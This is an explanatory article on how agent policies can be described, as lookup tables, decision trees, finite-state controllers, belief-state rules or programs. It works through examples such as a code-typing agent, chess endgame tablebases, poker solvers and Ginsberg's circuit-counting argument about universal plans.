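# Conditional Policies and Lookup Tables in Models of Agents

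## Policies, plans and lookup tables

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a person driving to work. A policy specifies what an agent does next, given anything it might have observed so far. Because a policy describes behaviour exactly without describing what goes on inside the agent, theorists can use policies to compare very different designs or to ask what the best possible behaviour would be.

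A policy written as a case-by-case list soon outgrows any memory anyone could build, because the number of things an agent might have observed multiplies with every step. But many policies have a short description. For example, "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain" covers every future morning in eight words. This raises the questions of when such descriptions exist, how much computation it takes to run or find them, and whether an observer can tell from behaviour alone if a system contains a list or a short description. The answers matter for formal theories of ideal agents and for the practical work of specifying and checking what an AI system will do.

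### The basic terms

Suppose that at each time step the agent receives one *observation* from a set O and then performs one *action* from a set A. The *observation history* at step t is the sequence o₁, o₂, …, oₜ of observations so far. A *policy* is a function π that assigns an action to every observation history, so the action at step t is π(o₁, …, oₜ).

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses "percepts" for what others call observations, and its "agent function" is a policy in the sense just given. Some writers reserve "policy" for a function of the current state of the world. That narrower sense works only when the agent can observe the whole state.

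A toy example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th ed., 2020) illustrates how a policy over histories can avoid the need for randomness. A robot vacuum cleaner moves between two squares, left and right, and has a dirt sensor but no location sensor. If it always moves left when it observes "clean", it gets stuck whenever it starts on the left square, and if it always moves right, it gets stuck whenever it starts on the right. Russell and Norvig let the robot flip a coin, which takes it to the other square in two steps on average. A policy over histories can instead move the robot right the first time the sensor reads "clean" and left the second time, so that it visits both squares wherever it began. From here on, policies are deterministic unless the text says otherwise. The history can therefore leave out the agent's own past actions,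 because the policy and the earlier observations determine them.

A *fixed plan* is a list of actions that the agent carries out in order, whatever it observes. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out that such a list is enough when the starting state is known and every action has a predictable effect. Otherwise it wastes information. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent hears a forecast (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and then decides whether to take an umbrella. There are two fixed plans, taking the umbrella and leaving it. A policy assigns one of these two choices to each of the three forecasts, so there are eight policies. Two of them make the same choice for every forecast and so match the fixed plans, while the other six make the choice depend on the forecast.

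A *conditional plan* describes a policy by specifying how to get from what the agent has observed to its next action. It can be a tree that branches on each observation or a machine with a few memory states. In *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque, 1996), it is a program in a simple robot language. A *lookup table* is the most literal conditional plan. It stores a separate row for each input and its action, and the agent finds the row that matches.

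### One function, two descriptions

A policy is a mathematical function that pairs each observation history with an action. Russell and Subramanian describe the agent function as "an entirely abstract entity", in contrast to the program that implements it. Tables and programs are descriptions of policies, so they have lengths in bits and running times, which a policy itself does not. Two descriptions specify the same policy exactly when they yield the same action for every observation history, even if they look very different.

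Russell and Norvig draw a parallel with square roots. Until the 1970s, engineers and schoolchildren looked up square roots in long printed tables. Electronic calculators replaced the tables with a five-line program for Newton's method, which starts from a guess g for the root of x and repeatedly replaces g with the average of g and x/g. For x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the successive values are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The switch from tables to programs changed how the square-root function was usually described, but not the function itself.

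Some properties belong to the function and others to the description, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up. Expected utility, the usual measure of how good a policy is, belongs to the function. Poole and Mackworth define it as

E(u | π) = Σ u(ω) · P(ω), summed over every world ω that satisfies π.

A world ω is one complete course of events, including the agent's decisions. It satisfies π if those decisions are the ones π assigns given what the agent has observed in ω. P(ω) is the world's probability and u(ω) its utility. The sum depends on the policy only through the actions it assigns. It is therefore the same for a table and a program that implement the same policy, and expected utility gives no reason to prefer either unless it includes a penalty for memory or time.

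The distinction between lookup tables and other programs is less sharp than the one between functions and descriptions. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood gives a working definition: a program is a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input-output pair and searches through them for the one it needs. Compressing the entries makes no difference, since one can still point to the row for any particular input. A reader of Harwood's post objected that real programs lie on a spectrum, and gave the example of a program that reduces its input to a remainder and then looks the remainder up. Harwood accepts that hybrids exist and considers a function that squares the last digit of a whole number. A program can extract the last digit and look it up in a ten-row table. It has no separate row for the input 4,317, because the row for 7 serves every number that ends in 7.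 The program as a whole is therefore not a lookup table under the definition, though it contains one. This seems right, because the first stage uses a regularity in the function, which a pure table does not.

### Counting rows and policies

How large is a full table? At the first step there are |O| possible histories, at the second |O|², and at step T there are |O|ᵀ. A table for an agent that lives for T steps has one row for each history of each length:

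rows = |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ᵀ.

A deterministic policy assigns one of |A| actions to each row independently, so the number of policies is |A| raised to the number of rows. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, the table has 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. The same agent has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed plans. With twenty steps, the table has 2,097,150 rows.

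The same growth appears with a single decision. If an agent makes a yes-or-no decision based on n yes-or-no observations, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of observations, and Poole and Mackworth give the number of possible decision functions as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. In another of their examples, an agent that may receive a report of a fire decides whether to check for smoke, and then whether to call for help. There are four possible functions from the report to the first decision. At the second decision, the agent may be in any of eight situations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 functions, so even this small problem has 4 × 256 = 1,024 policies.

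Readers who compare sources will meet slightly different totals. Kaelbling and colleagues represent a policy as a tree: the top node holds the first action, and one branch for each possible observation leads down to a node with the next action. Their agent acts before it has observed anything. To build a tree of t steps one chooses a top action and then attaches a tree of t − 1 steps to each branch, so the number Nₜ of trees obeys

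N₁ = |A| and Nₜ = |A| · (Nₜ₋₁)^|O|.

With two actions and two observations, the sequence begins 2, 8, 128 and reaches 2¹⁰²³ at ten steps. An agent that observes first needs one such tree for each of the two possible first observations, so it has (2¹⁰²³)² = 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, the figure above. The count grows in the same way under both conventions, which differ only in whether the agent observes before its first action.

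### An agent that types a code

A small task makes the contrast concrete. An agent is shown a six-digit code, one digit at a time, and must then type it. The task takes twelve steps. In the first six the observation is a digit and the right action is to wait. In the last six the observation is a bare prompt, the same every time, and the right action is to press the next key of the code. Part of the table, for the code 470991, looks like this:

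| Observation history | Action |
|---|---|
| 4 | wait |
| 4, 7 | wait |
| 4, 7, 0, 9, 9, 1 | wait |
| 4, 7, 0, 9, 9, 1, prompt | type 4 |
| 4, 7, 0, 9, 9, 1, prompt, prompt | type 7 |

While the agent reads, its history may be any string of one to six digits, which makes 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,110 rows. While it types, each of the six steps needs a row for each of the million codes, which adds 6,000,000 rows for a total of 7,111,110. This count excludes histories that cannot occur, such as a prompt before the first digit. A table with a row for every string of up to twelve symbols from the ten digits and the prompt would have about 3.45 trillion rows.

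A program for the same policy takes a few lines:

```
store = empty list
at each step:
    if the observation is a digit, add it to the end of store and wait
    if it is a prompt, type the first digit in store and remove it
```

This program and the table of seven million rows produce the same action on every history that can occur. If the code has twenty digits instead of six, the program stays the same, except that a programmer who reserves memory for the digits in advance has to change one number. The program then needs about 67 bits to store the digits while it runs, up from 20. The table needs about 2.1 × 10²¹ rows, over 10²⁰ of them for the reading steps.

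No fixed plan does well here. If all codes are equally likely, any fixed sequence of six key presses is right one time in a million. The agent also can't save space by looking only at the latest observation, since every prompt is identical and the correct key depends on what came before. Ignoring the history does work in some tasks. If the robot vacuum cleaner can sense its location as well as dirt, it has four possible observations, and a sensible rule is to clean a dirty square and move on from a clean one. Russell and Norvig note that ignoring the past cuts the relevant cases from 4ᵀ sequences to 4. The code-typing program also discards some information, but it has to keep the digits it has not yet typed.

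### The table-driven agent

The table-driven agent in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the best-known example of the size problem. Its short program stores a list of all observations so far and a table with an action for every possible list. When a new observation arrives, the program adds it to the list, looks up the list in the table and returns the matching action. Everything specific to the task is in the table, which the designer must fill in beforehand.

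The textbook then calculates how large the table would be for an automated taxi. One camera (eight are typical) delivers 30 frames a second, each of 1080 × 720 pixels with 24 bits of colour, or roughly 70 megabytes a second. For an hour's driving the table would have more than 10^600,000,000,000 entries. A frame holds about 18.7 million bits and an hour contains 108,000 frames, so an hour of video is a string of about two trillion bits. The number of possible videos is therefore 2 to the power of about two trillion, which has some 607 billion digits. An ordinary disk can hold an hour of footage, which comes to about 250 gigabytes, but nobody can store a separate row for every hour of footage that the camera might have delivered.

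Russell and Norvig say the lookup table for chess, which they call "a tiny, well-behaved fragment of the real world", would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries. The observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Russell and Norvig draw three consequences: no physical agent has the space to store such a table, no designer has the time to write it, and no agent could learn all the right entries from experience. The table-driven agent would still do what its designers want, given a correct table, so they object only to specifying its behaviour with a table. For them, the central challenge of AI is therefore to write small programs that produce rational behaviour "rather than from a vast table". They ask whether AI can do for intelligent behaviour in general what Newton did for square roots, and say they believe it can. The sizes of the tables rule out using them, but do not show that a small program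 exists for any particular policy.

### What "feasible" can mean

The three consequences concern different kinds of feasibility, which are easy to confuse. A policy is feasible to store if some description of it fits in the available memory. It is feasible to run if the machine can get from the observation to the action before the action is due. It is feasible to find if a designer or a learning process can come up with the description.

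Russell and Subramanian define Feasible(M), for a machine M, as the set of agent functions that some program on M can implement, with each action produced at the right step. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, which only require a program that eventually reaches the answer. For example, a short chess program can search every line of play to the end and choose the best move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under tournament rules, an agent running this program loses on time, so the policy it implements is to make no move before time runs out, rather than to play the best move.

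The size of a policy does not determine how hard it is to find. The code-typing table is large, but anyone with the short program can produce it by running the program on all million codes and recording the results. Without such a shortcut, the search can be infeasible even when the policy has a small description. Poole and Mackworth warn that listing all the policies and looking for the best is very inefficient, and the ten-step agent above already has 2²⁰⁴⁶ of them. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits. Only finitely many programs fit, so at least one must have the best expected results in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters, but they do not identify it. That program fits in memory by definition, and its score already accounts for the chess clock.

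## Plans that compute the next action

Every conditional plan chooses actions using some combination of what the designer stored beforehand and what the agent computes after an observation arrives. With a full lookup table, the designer stores every answer and the agent only has to find the right row. At the other extreme, the agent stores a model of its situation and computes each action when it is needed. Several intermediate forms save space by treating many histories the same way, so they cannot express a policy that requires different actions for those histories.

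### Decision trees

A decision tree has a test at each branching point, such as "is the forecast rain?", and one branch for each answer. The agent stores the tree and its current position in it. When an observation arrives, the agent makes one comparison to find the matching branch, follows it, and performs the action there.

A decision tree stays small when most of its branches end quickly. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) uses the example of a robot that must chop through a trunk of unknown thickness. Each chop removes one unit, and after each chop the robot can check whether the trunk still stands. If the thickness is a whole number from 1 to 10, the tree is a single line of ten chops with nine checks between them. The plan ends at any check that finds the trunk fallen, and the tenth chop needs no check because the trunk must have fallen by then. A table with a row for every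 string of one to nine results ("standing" or "fallen") would have 1,022 rows.

For the code-typing agent, which reads six digits and then types them, a tree is no smaller than the lookup table. Because every digit matters, each of the million codes needs its own branch with its own six keystrokes. The tree has 7,111,110 nodes below its starting point, one for each row of the table.

Designers can shrink some trees by storing repeated parts only once. The result is a decision diagram, in which several branches may lead to the same node. *Memory Limited Strategy Optimization*, a textbook chapter on control problems with scarce memory, works through the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂), where ∧ means "and", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". The full tree tests x₁ and then tests x₂ on both branches. Both tests of x₂ have the same outcomes, so they can be merged. Both branches from x₁ then lead to the same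 node, so the test of x₁ can be removed, leaving a single test of x₂.

The chapter estimates that a diagram with b tests takes 4(2b + 2)⌈log₂(b + 7)⌉ bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A diagram with one test therefore takes 48 bits. A table for a function with n input bits and m output bits takes (n + m)2ⁿ bits, which is only 12 for this example, so the table is shorter. But for a function that returns one particular bit out of 100, the diagram still has one test and needs only about seven extra bits to name the input it reads, while the table takes 101 × 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 2¹⁰⁷.

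A finite tree or diagram without cycles has a longest path, so it can't express a plan with no limit on its number of steps. For example, a robot with a ten-chop plan stops one chop too early if the trunk is eleven units thick.

### Tables on the latest observation

An agent can also keep a table with one row per observation and ignore everything that came before. The table has |O| rows, and the agent does one lookup at each step. Two histories that end in the same observation always lead to the same action. In the code-typing task, such a table therefore does no better than a fixed plan.

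If the agent may instead type each digit as soon as it appears, ten rows are enough for a code of any length: on 0 type 0, on 1 type 1, and so on up to 9. The agent needed memory in the original task because it had to wait six steps between seeing a digit and typing it. The number of possible codes is the same in both tasks, so it alone does not explain the size of the original table. If the agent has to type each digit one step late, it must remember one digit, which takes ten memory states. A delay of two steps takes 100 states, and a delay of k steps takes 10ᵏ.

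The amount of memory a policy needs therefore depends partly on when the agent acts. If a controller needs too much memory, an engineer can sometimes let the agent act earlier, or keep the information visible until the agent needs it, instead of looking for a better way to store the history.

### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller replaces the history with one of a fixed number of memory states. It stores a rule that gives the next state for each current state and observation, together with the action for each state. When an observation arrives, the agent applies the rule and performs the action. In Belle's notation, γ assigns an action to each state except the final one, and δ gives the next state. The controller for the chopping robot has three states:

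| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | chop | Check |
| Check | see if the trunk stands | Start if it stands, End if it has fallen |
| End | none | none |

This controller works for a trunk of any thickness because the robot can loop between the states Start and Check as often as necessary, without having to count its chops.

A controller for the code-typing task must store the digits it has not yet typed. While the agent reads, these digits can form any string of length zero to six, which requires 1,111,111 states. While it types, up to five digits remain after each keystroke, which adds 111,111 states for a total of 1,222,222. This count assumes that the action can depend on both the current state and the latest observation. If the state alone must determine the action, as in Belle's definition, the controller needs about 2.2 million states.

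An agent whose controller has a million states needs only 20 bits of memory to record which state it is in, less than three characters of ordinary text. Each further bit doubles the number of possible states. Russell and Subramanian's eight-megabyte computer is itself a finite-state controller, with about 2 to the power 67 million possible states. The memory an agent uses while running therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of situations its controller can tell apart.

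A full list of the controller's possible moves between states has 2,222,220 entries. That is less than a third of the number of rows in the lookup table, because the controller merges histories once their differences no longer matter. For example, after an agent has typed the first two digits of either 470991 or 120991, only 0991 remains, so the controller uses the same state for both. The short program with its list of digits describes all of these moves in a few lines. A program with a fixed amount of memory is therefore also a finite-state controller, but its designer has written a rule for the moves instead of listing them.

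No controller with a fixed number of states can handle codes of every length, since it needs at least 10ⁿ states to distinguish the possible codes once the agent has read all n digits. An agent that can write notes on paper and read them back avoids this limit by using the paper as memory. A small controller has the advantage that engineers can check every state against a model of its surroundings.

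### Policies on belief states

An agent that cannot see the state of the world can keep a *belief state*, which gives a probability b(s) to each possible state s. It stores its starting probabilities, a model of how actions change the world and produce observations, and a rule that assigns an action to each belief state. After the agent has performed action a and observed o, it computes the new probability of each state s′:

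b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum is the probability of s′ after the action, before the agent takes the observation into account. The first factor weights this probability by how likely the observation is in s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra give the example of an agent facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, the probability for the left becomes 0.85. If it hears the tiger there again, the probability becomes 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or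 about 0.97, while a sound from the right returns it to 0.5. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two, the value is about 6.7. A rule such as "listen until one side has a probability above 0.95, then open the other door" gives an action after every sequence of sounds, however long.

In this example, the agent doesn't need to compute the probabilities while it runs. Listening does not move the tiger, so the belief state depends only on how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right. The agent opens a door when this difference reaches two in either direction, a threshold the designer finds by using Bayes' formula once. A controller with five states, for differences from −2 to +2, implements the same policy by counting.

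This shortcut isn't always available. In Belle's version with a noisy sensor, the robot initially gives each thickness from 1 to 10 a probability of 0.1, and its readings follow a normal distribution around the true thickness with variance 0.25. After a reading of exactly 5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.79 to a thickness of 5 and about 0.11 each to 4 and 6. Because readings can take any value, there are infinitely many possible belief states, and the robot cannot keep a separate row for each.

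Without probabilities, an agent can store the set of states that remain possible. Lang and Zanuttini's slides, *Knowledge Based Programs as Plans*, give an example with three yes-or-no facts, where the agent knows only that the second and third are both true or both false. That leaves four possible states. A test then shows that the first and second are not both true, which leaves three.

Belief states can also take up far more room than the history they summarise. After the code-typing agent has read 4 and 7, 10,000 codes remain possible, each with probability 1/10,000. Either a list of probabilities for all million codes or just the two digits would describe this situation correctly. A belief-state policy can therefore be compact only if it has a compact way to write down beliefs.

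Such a policy also cannot treat two histories differently if they lead to the same belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this does not lower expected utility, because a correctly computed belief state keeps everything in the history that bears on the future. This guarantee depends on the model. If the tiger sometimes changes doors, contrary to the model, the order of the sounds matters, and an agent that only counts them loses information it needs.

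### Plans as programs

A program adds variables to the loops and branches of a controller. The agent stores the instructions and the current values of the variables, and after each observation it runs the program until the program reaches an action. With enough memory, a program can express any computable policy, but it may take too long to reach the next action or never reach it.

*Tractability of Planning with Loops* (2015) gives three reasons to want loops in plans. A short plan with loops can repeat an action many times, handle uncertainty about how many repetitions are needed, and apply to more situations. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose laundry plan should not depend on the exact number of clothes.

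Hector Levesque noted in 1996 that researchers had built programs to generate conditional plans without a clear general definition of a correct plan. He proposed that a program with loops and sensing is a correct plan if the robot knows at the outset that the program will lead to a situation in which the goal holds. In Belle's precise restatement, running the program must end in a situation where the goal is true, for every starting situation that the robot considers possible. The chopping controller meets this definition because it stops with the trunk down for every thickness from 1 to 10.

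Knowing that a plan will work does not require knowing which actions it will involve. The slides for *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing* give this plan for catching a flight:

```
go to the airport
check the departures board
if the flight is at gate A, go to gate A and board
otherwise, go to gate B and board
```

At home, the traveller doesn't know which gate to use but knows that the plan will lead to the plane. Without the second line, the plan would still describe a correct sequence of actions for each case, but the traveller could not follow it, because the "if" would depend on a fact the traveller has no way to learn. Levesque's analysis covers variants of a plan that have missing or redundant sensing steps. A second look at the board would waste time, but the plan would still be correct.

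This requirement separates a plan from a specification of good behaviour. "Go to the right gate" is short and correct, but a traveller can follow it only if they can work out from their observations which gate is right. Drew McDermott adds a further requirement by defining a plan as a program whose execution the agent itself can reason about. *ccgolog*, a paper on a language for robot controllers, adopts his definition. A program that nobody can analyse in advance may implement an excellent policy and still not be a plan in this sense.

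Levesque assumed that sensors are exact and actions have predictable effects, and left noisy sensors as an open problem. Belle took up that problem by replacing the set of possible situations with degrees of belief. With a noisy sensor, the trunk may still be standing after a single reading of "fallen", so the three-state controller may stop too soon.

### One plan for many problems

Generalized planning is the search for one plan that solves every problem in a collection, each of which could be solved by its own fixed plan. *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (2023) defines a generalized plan Π as a solution to the problems P₁, …, P_T if exec(Π, Pₜ) solves Pₜ for every t from 1 to T. Here exec(Π, Pₜ) is the sequence of actions that results from running Π on Pₜ.

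The paper illustrates the definition with six-element lists that an agent must sort by swapping elements. For one list, the fixed plan swaps positions 0 and 5, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. Another list requires swapping positions 0 and 2, and 3 and 5. A *sorting network* sorts both lists. It is a fixed series of comparisons between pairs of positions, and the agent swaps a pair only if the two elements are in the wrong order. The same network sorts all 720 possible orders of six different elements.

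A sorting network for six elements does not sort seven, but an earlier paper with the same title, *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (2021), presents an algorithm that searches for programs that sort or reverse a list of any length. The programs use pointers, which are variables that hold a position in the list. Their jumps depend on only four simple features, which leaves fewer candidate programs to search through. In *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024), the same kind of program solves puzzles about coloured grids. One program steps through the objects in a grid with one pointer and through the colours with another, and turns every one-pixel object black.

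The formal definition requires success only on the T listed problems, so a lookup table with a ready-made plan for each one would qualify as well as a sorting program. To rule out the table, one has to require a short plan or test the plan on other problems. Making sure that the plan works for lists of every length requires a proof.

Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, in *Learning Generalized Plans Using Abstract Counting* (2008), transform ordinary plans into algorithm-like plans whose loops work for varying numbers of objects. Levesque's planner, in *Planning with Loops* (2005), generates plans with loops but leaves verifying them as a separate task. This makes plans easier to generate, but a plan is only a candidate until it is verified.

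### Planning at run time

An agent that plans at run time stores a model of how its actions change the world, a goal or utility function, and a search procedure, but no precomputed choices of action. When an observation arrives, the agent searches for a good action, performs it, and searches again after the next observation.

For the code-typing task, a designer could store only the rule that the typed code must match the displayed one. At each prompt, the agent would use its model to try each of the ten keys and choose the one that keeps the match. This search would replace the stored actions, but the agent would still need about 20 bits to remember the digits, as the controller does, because search can't recover forgotten observations.

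Run-time planning cannot express policies whose actions take longer to compute than the time available. The policy a program follows also depends on the machine and the time allowed for each action. For example, a chess program given a minute for each move often chooses different moves than it would if given a second.

Marcel Schoppers and Matthew Ginsberg argued in the late 1980s about whether agents should store an answer for every situation. Chess and poker allow a numerical comparison between doing so and not doing so.

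### Chess endgames

An endgame tablebase is a lookup table for chess positions with only a few pieces left. Programs build it backwards, listing first all checkmates, then the positions from which one move gives mate, then those in which every move by the defender leads to a position already on the list, and so on. When the list stops growing, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programs have to build the smaller tables first.

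| Pieces | Legal positions | Size of the tables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 420 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8, with opposing pawns | 500 trillion | 69 terabytes |
| 8, all | 38,000 trillion | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece tables in 2018, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Their format, Syzygy, takes about a third of a bit per position on average. A compressed Syzygy table is still a lookup table by Harwood's definition.

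The table for eight pieces is incomplete. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a post from early 2026, Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have published tables online for positions where at least one white and one black pawn block each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position that the older tables cover. This let Bourzutschky build the tables without first solving all other eight-piece endings. The tables cover 1.3 percent of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. A designer who knows which situations an agent is likely to meet can therefore leave out nearly all the rows and still have an answer about half the time.

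A full set of 8-piece tables remains unlikely for some years. De Man, who posts under the name of his format (syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, May 2026), has written a program that could in principle generate the set on ordinary hardware. He generated the table for four knights against two rooks in 5 hours and 40 minutes. That table is an easy case because swapping identical pieces doesn't change the position, which makes the table 48 times smaller. He estimates about twelve days for each of the largest tables without pawns and about a month for the largest with one pawn. The full set has 2,520 tables. He does not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030, and he sees storage as the main obstacle ("who wants to host 2 PB of data").

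Using a stored policy still takes some computation. The new chess tables store each position's distance to checkmate, or to a winning capture or promotion, instead of a move. To choose a move, the Lichess server looks up every position that a legal move could produce and compares the results. For each position, it guesses which side is winning, finds the right compressed block with a binary search, reads the block and unpacks it as far as the entry it needs. If the guess is wrong or the position is a draw, the server needs a second lookup.

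In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (2024), Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tried storing the same values as decision trees, decision diagrams and simplified logical formulas instead of using Syzygy. These alternatives answered queries faster than Syzygy but took up more space.

A table may add little to an agent that can search. In a February 2026 test included in the thread *Tablebase suggestion* on a chess programming forum, the chess engine Stockfish played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself with the six-piece tables. The copy with the tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a difference of 1.3 rating points with a margin of error of 1.5. Search alone evidently gets the right result in most endings, at least against an opponent of the same strength.

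In rare positions the difference is large. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes one where an engine at full power finds Black's best move but rates the position as only slightly better, although the table shows a win. The longest wins are far beyond any search. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points to an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves to win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

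### Poker

A table for poker needs a row for each observation history, because a player's earlier bets are evidence about hidden cards. A chess tablebase can ignore how the game reached a position, since the board shows nearly everything that matters. Game theorists call a player's observation history an *information set*. Poker policies are also random, with probabilities for folding, calling and raising at each information set, because a predictable player is easy to exploit.

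In 2015 the program Cepheus used a stored policy of this kind to play heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) put the number of information sets at over 10¹⁴. At one byte each, an uncompressed table would take 100 terabytes. They computed the policy on 4,800 processors in 68 days, which would have taken a single processor nearly 900 years. In their method, a variant of *counterfactual regret minimization*, the program plays against itself many times. For each information set, it adds up how much better each action would have done, then shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals.

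*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes the game as "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of a game, but not every position that only bad play could produce. Michael Bowling explains "essentially" in the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015). Someone who played the best possible counter-strategy without mistakes, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, still could not be 95 percent sure of having an edge. Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)* gives the edge as 0.000986 big blinds per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Over those 70 years, or about 61 million hands, the player would win some 60,000 big blinds on average, an amount that luck could also explain. No future program can beat the stored policy by more than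 that edge per game on average.

In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to store a row for each. *DeepStack* (2017) presents a program of the same name that solves each situation as it arises. At every decision, the program looks ahead a limited number of actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond that. It plays according to the solution, then discards it and starts afresh at the next decision.

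DeepStack still has to carry 2,652 numbers from one decision to the next, in place of the full history of bets. For each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, it keeps the probability that it would have reached this point with that hand, and a value for that hand if the opponent holds it. With these numbers, DeepStack beat professional players over about 44,000 hands of poker.

Libratus, which Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed independently at Carnegie Mellon University, combined both methods. It played the early part of each hand from a stored strategy for a simplified version of the game and computed a new strategy only near the end. It defeated four professional specialists in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm combined the two methods similarly in Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019.

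Chess engines with tablebases do the reverse, searching early in the game and looking up the answer at the end. Many different chess games can lead to the same ending, so each stored row serves all of them. A poker ending depends on the bets that led to it, so a stored row is much less likely to be reused. But few actions remain near the end of a hand, and the program has time to compute the answer.

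## Whether useful policies have short descriptions

Programs store chess endings row by row because nobody knows a short rule that gives the right result in all of them. For the code-typing task, a rule a few lines long is enough. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that most policies are like the chess endings, because any explicit description of them grows exponentially with the number of things the agent can sense. David Chapman and Marcel Schoppers replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. Much of their dispute is about how far a proof about most policies applies to the few an agent needs.

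### Universal plans

Schoppers introduced the term "universal plan" in 1987, in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. A classical planner takes a starting state and a goal, and produces a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Schoppers's planner took only the goal and specified a reaction to each situation that might arise. His example, as Ginsberg recounts it, was a world of toy blocks in which a baby sometimes knocks the blocks down. A fixed plan fails the first time the baby interferes. A robot with a universal plan looks at where the blocks are now and performs the action stored for that arrangement.

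Ginsberg defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions, meaning actions that the agent can carry out immediately. Such a function is a policy that depends only on the latest observation. Restricting the actions to primitive ones excludes the entry "think about your situation and decide what to do next", which would make every conventional planner a universal plan with a single row. Ginsberg grants that some function u describes how the agent should behave. He asks whether a designer can give the agent an explicit description of all of u, or only a method for computing u(s) once the agent is in situation s.

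### Counting circuits

Schoppers wrote his plans as decision trees, while Nils Nilsson and Stanley Rosenschein proposed circuits of logic gates. Ginsberg works with circuits because they are somewhat more general. Each gate takes two bits and returns one. It can return 0 or 1 for each of the four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of gate. The agent has *n* sensors that read 0 or 1, and *a* actuators that are on or off.

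Ginsberg assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, so there are 2ⁿ situations. He also assumes that the current readings are enough to determine the right action, so the agent needs no memory.

A universal plan assigns one of the 2ᵃ settings of the actuators to each of the 2ⁿ situations, so

number of plans = (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) = 2^(a · 2ⁿ).

To specify a circuit with g gates, a designer first chooses the kind of each gate, which can be done in 16^g ways. The designer then connects the wires. Each gate has two inputs and each actuator has one, so there are 2g + a connections to make, and each can come from any of the n sensors or g gates. This gives

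number of circuits ≤ 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a).

Each circuit implements at most one plan, so if there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. If there are far fewer, nearly all plans have none. The base-2 logarithm of the number of plans is a · 2ⁿ. For the number of circuits with g gates, it is 4g + (2g + a) · log₂(g + n), which grows only slightly faster than g. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. Ginsberg concludes that a universal plan can be expected to need on the order of 2ⁿ gates.

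Two older theorems make this more precise for a single output bit. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions of n bits need at least about 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov proved in 1965 that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004, *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*). Nearly all functions therefore need about as many gates as the function that needs the most.

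### An agent with twenty sensors

An agent with twenty binary sensors and one actuator can face 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. In each one it only decides whether to act, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible plans. There are at most about 2^652,000 circuits with 20,000 gates, so they can implement no more than one plan in 2^396,000. The number of circuits exceeds the number of plans only at about 31,000 gates.

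Shannon's estimate is higher, at 2²⁰/20 or about 52,400 gates. Most of the difference arises because Ginsberg counts two circuits as different even if they differ only in how their gates are numbered, and there are g! ways to number g gates. Dividing his count by g! raises the crossing point to about 49,800.

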